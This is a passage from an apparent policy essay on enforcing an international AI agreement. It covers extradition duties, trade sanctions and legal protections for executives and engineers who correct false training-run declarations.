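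Treaties can also oblige a country to extradite a suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. The UN Convention against Torture does this, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal had broken it by failing to act against Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016. The duty helped because Senegal had not taken part in his crimes and eventually chose to comply. Such a duty does not guarantee a trial, since prosecutors may decide in good faith that the evidence is too weak, and a complicit government could abuse that discretion. Extradition is also unlikely between the two leading AI powers, because Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

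Trade restrictions need much less cooperation from the suspect's government. Parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, can recommend suspending trade in those species with a country that has not filed its annual reports for three years in a row without good reason. Members of an AI agreement could similarly stop selling advanced chips to a country that refused to investigate a false declaration, or close their markets to the company's models. Any country where the company sold a model could also prosecute the signer over the false record in its own courts, as the United States does with false ship records, if it could gain custody of the signer.

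Trade restrictions would probably be the most effective measure against a complicit government, but they would also harm innocent companies. Imposing them should require stronger evidence than a single statistical alarm. A duty to prosecute or extradite is more useful against a government that is merely reluctant, while joint investigations mainly help governments that already want to act.

### Protecting people who correct a declaration

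Criminal liability can also discourage honesty. Suppose the executive believed the July date when she signed and didn't learn about August until October. If she corrects the certificate, she proves that the first version was false and invites questions about when she found out. Her lawyers might advise her to wait. Engineers might avoid answering inspectors' questions for the same reason.

Under American law, a witness who lies under oath but admits it during the same court proceeding can sometimes avoid prosecution, if the lie has not yet affected the case or come to light. Section 1001 has no such defence, so an AI agreement would need national laws that provide one.

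Experience with environmental law suggests that protection from punishment encourages disclosure, but mainly of lesser violations. Under its audit policy, the Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives punitive fines for companies that find a violation themselves, report it within 21 days and correct it. They must normally report before an inspection or a complaint would have revealed the violation. The agency generally does not recommend prosecuting a company that qualifies, but it may still recommend charges against individual managers or employees.

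Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, such as inspections, and if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Immunity therefore seems to work best when companies also expect to be caught. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those regulators had found by their usual methods. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more often concerned reporting than emissions. AI companies may well do the same, disclosing small errors such as a mistyped compute total while hiding a forbidden training run.

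A protected correction to an AI declaration could have these conditions:

- the signer files it within 30 days of learning about the error
- she files it before inspectors announce a visit or ask about the subject
- the original entry remains on file, with an explanation of the change
- prosecutors may not use the correction itself as evidence that she knew the first version was false
- the protection does not cover the forbidden run, or a first version that other evidence shows she knew was false

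The second condition prevents a company from filing a low figure and correcting it only when inspectors are on their way. The fourth gives an honest signer a reason to come forward. The fifth leaves a deliberate liar open to prosecution, so someone who lied and now regrets it has less reason to confess. A reduced sentence might persuade some of these people, but full immunity would let an executive lie for months at little risk.

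Engineers need separate protection, because a company's right to amend a form does little for an employee who made the original mistake. Aviation offers a useful model, in which pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally does not penalise those who report an unintentional violation within ten days, although the scheme excludes crimes and accidents. An AI inspectorate could likewise place its interviewers in a separate office and promise that prosecutors would not use an engineer's truthful answers against her. Prosecutors would then have to prove any case against her from other evidence and record where they got it.
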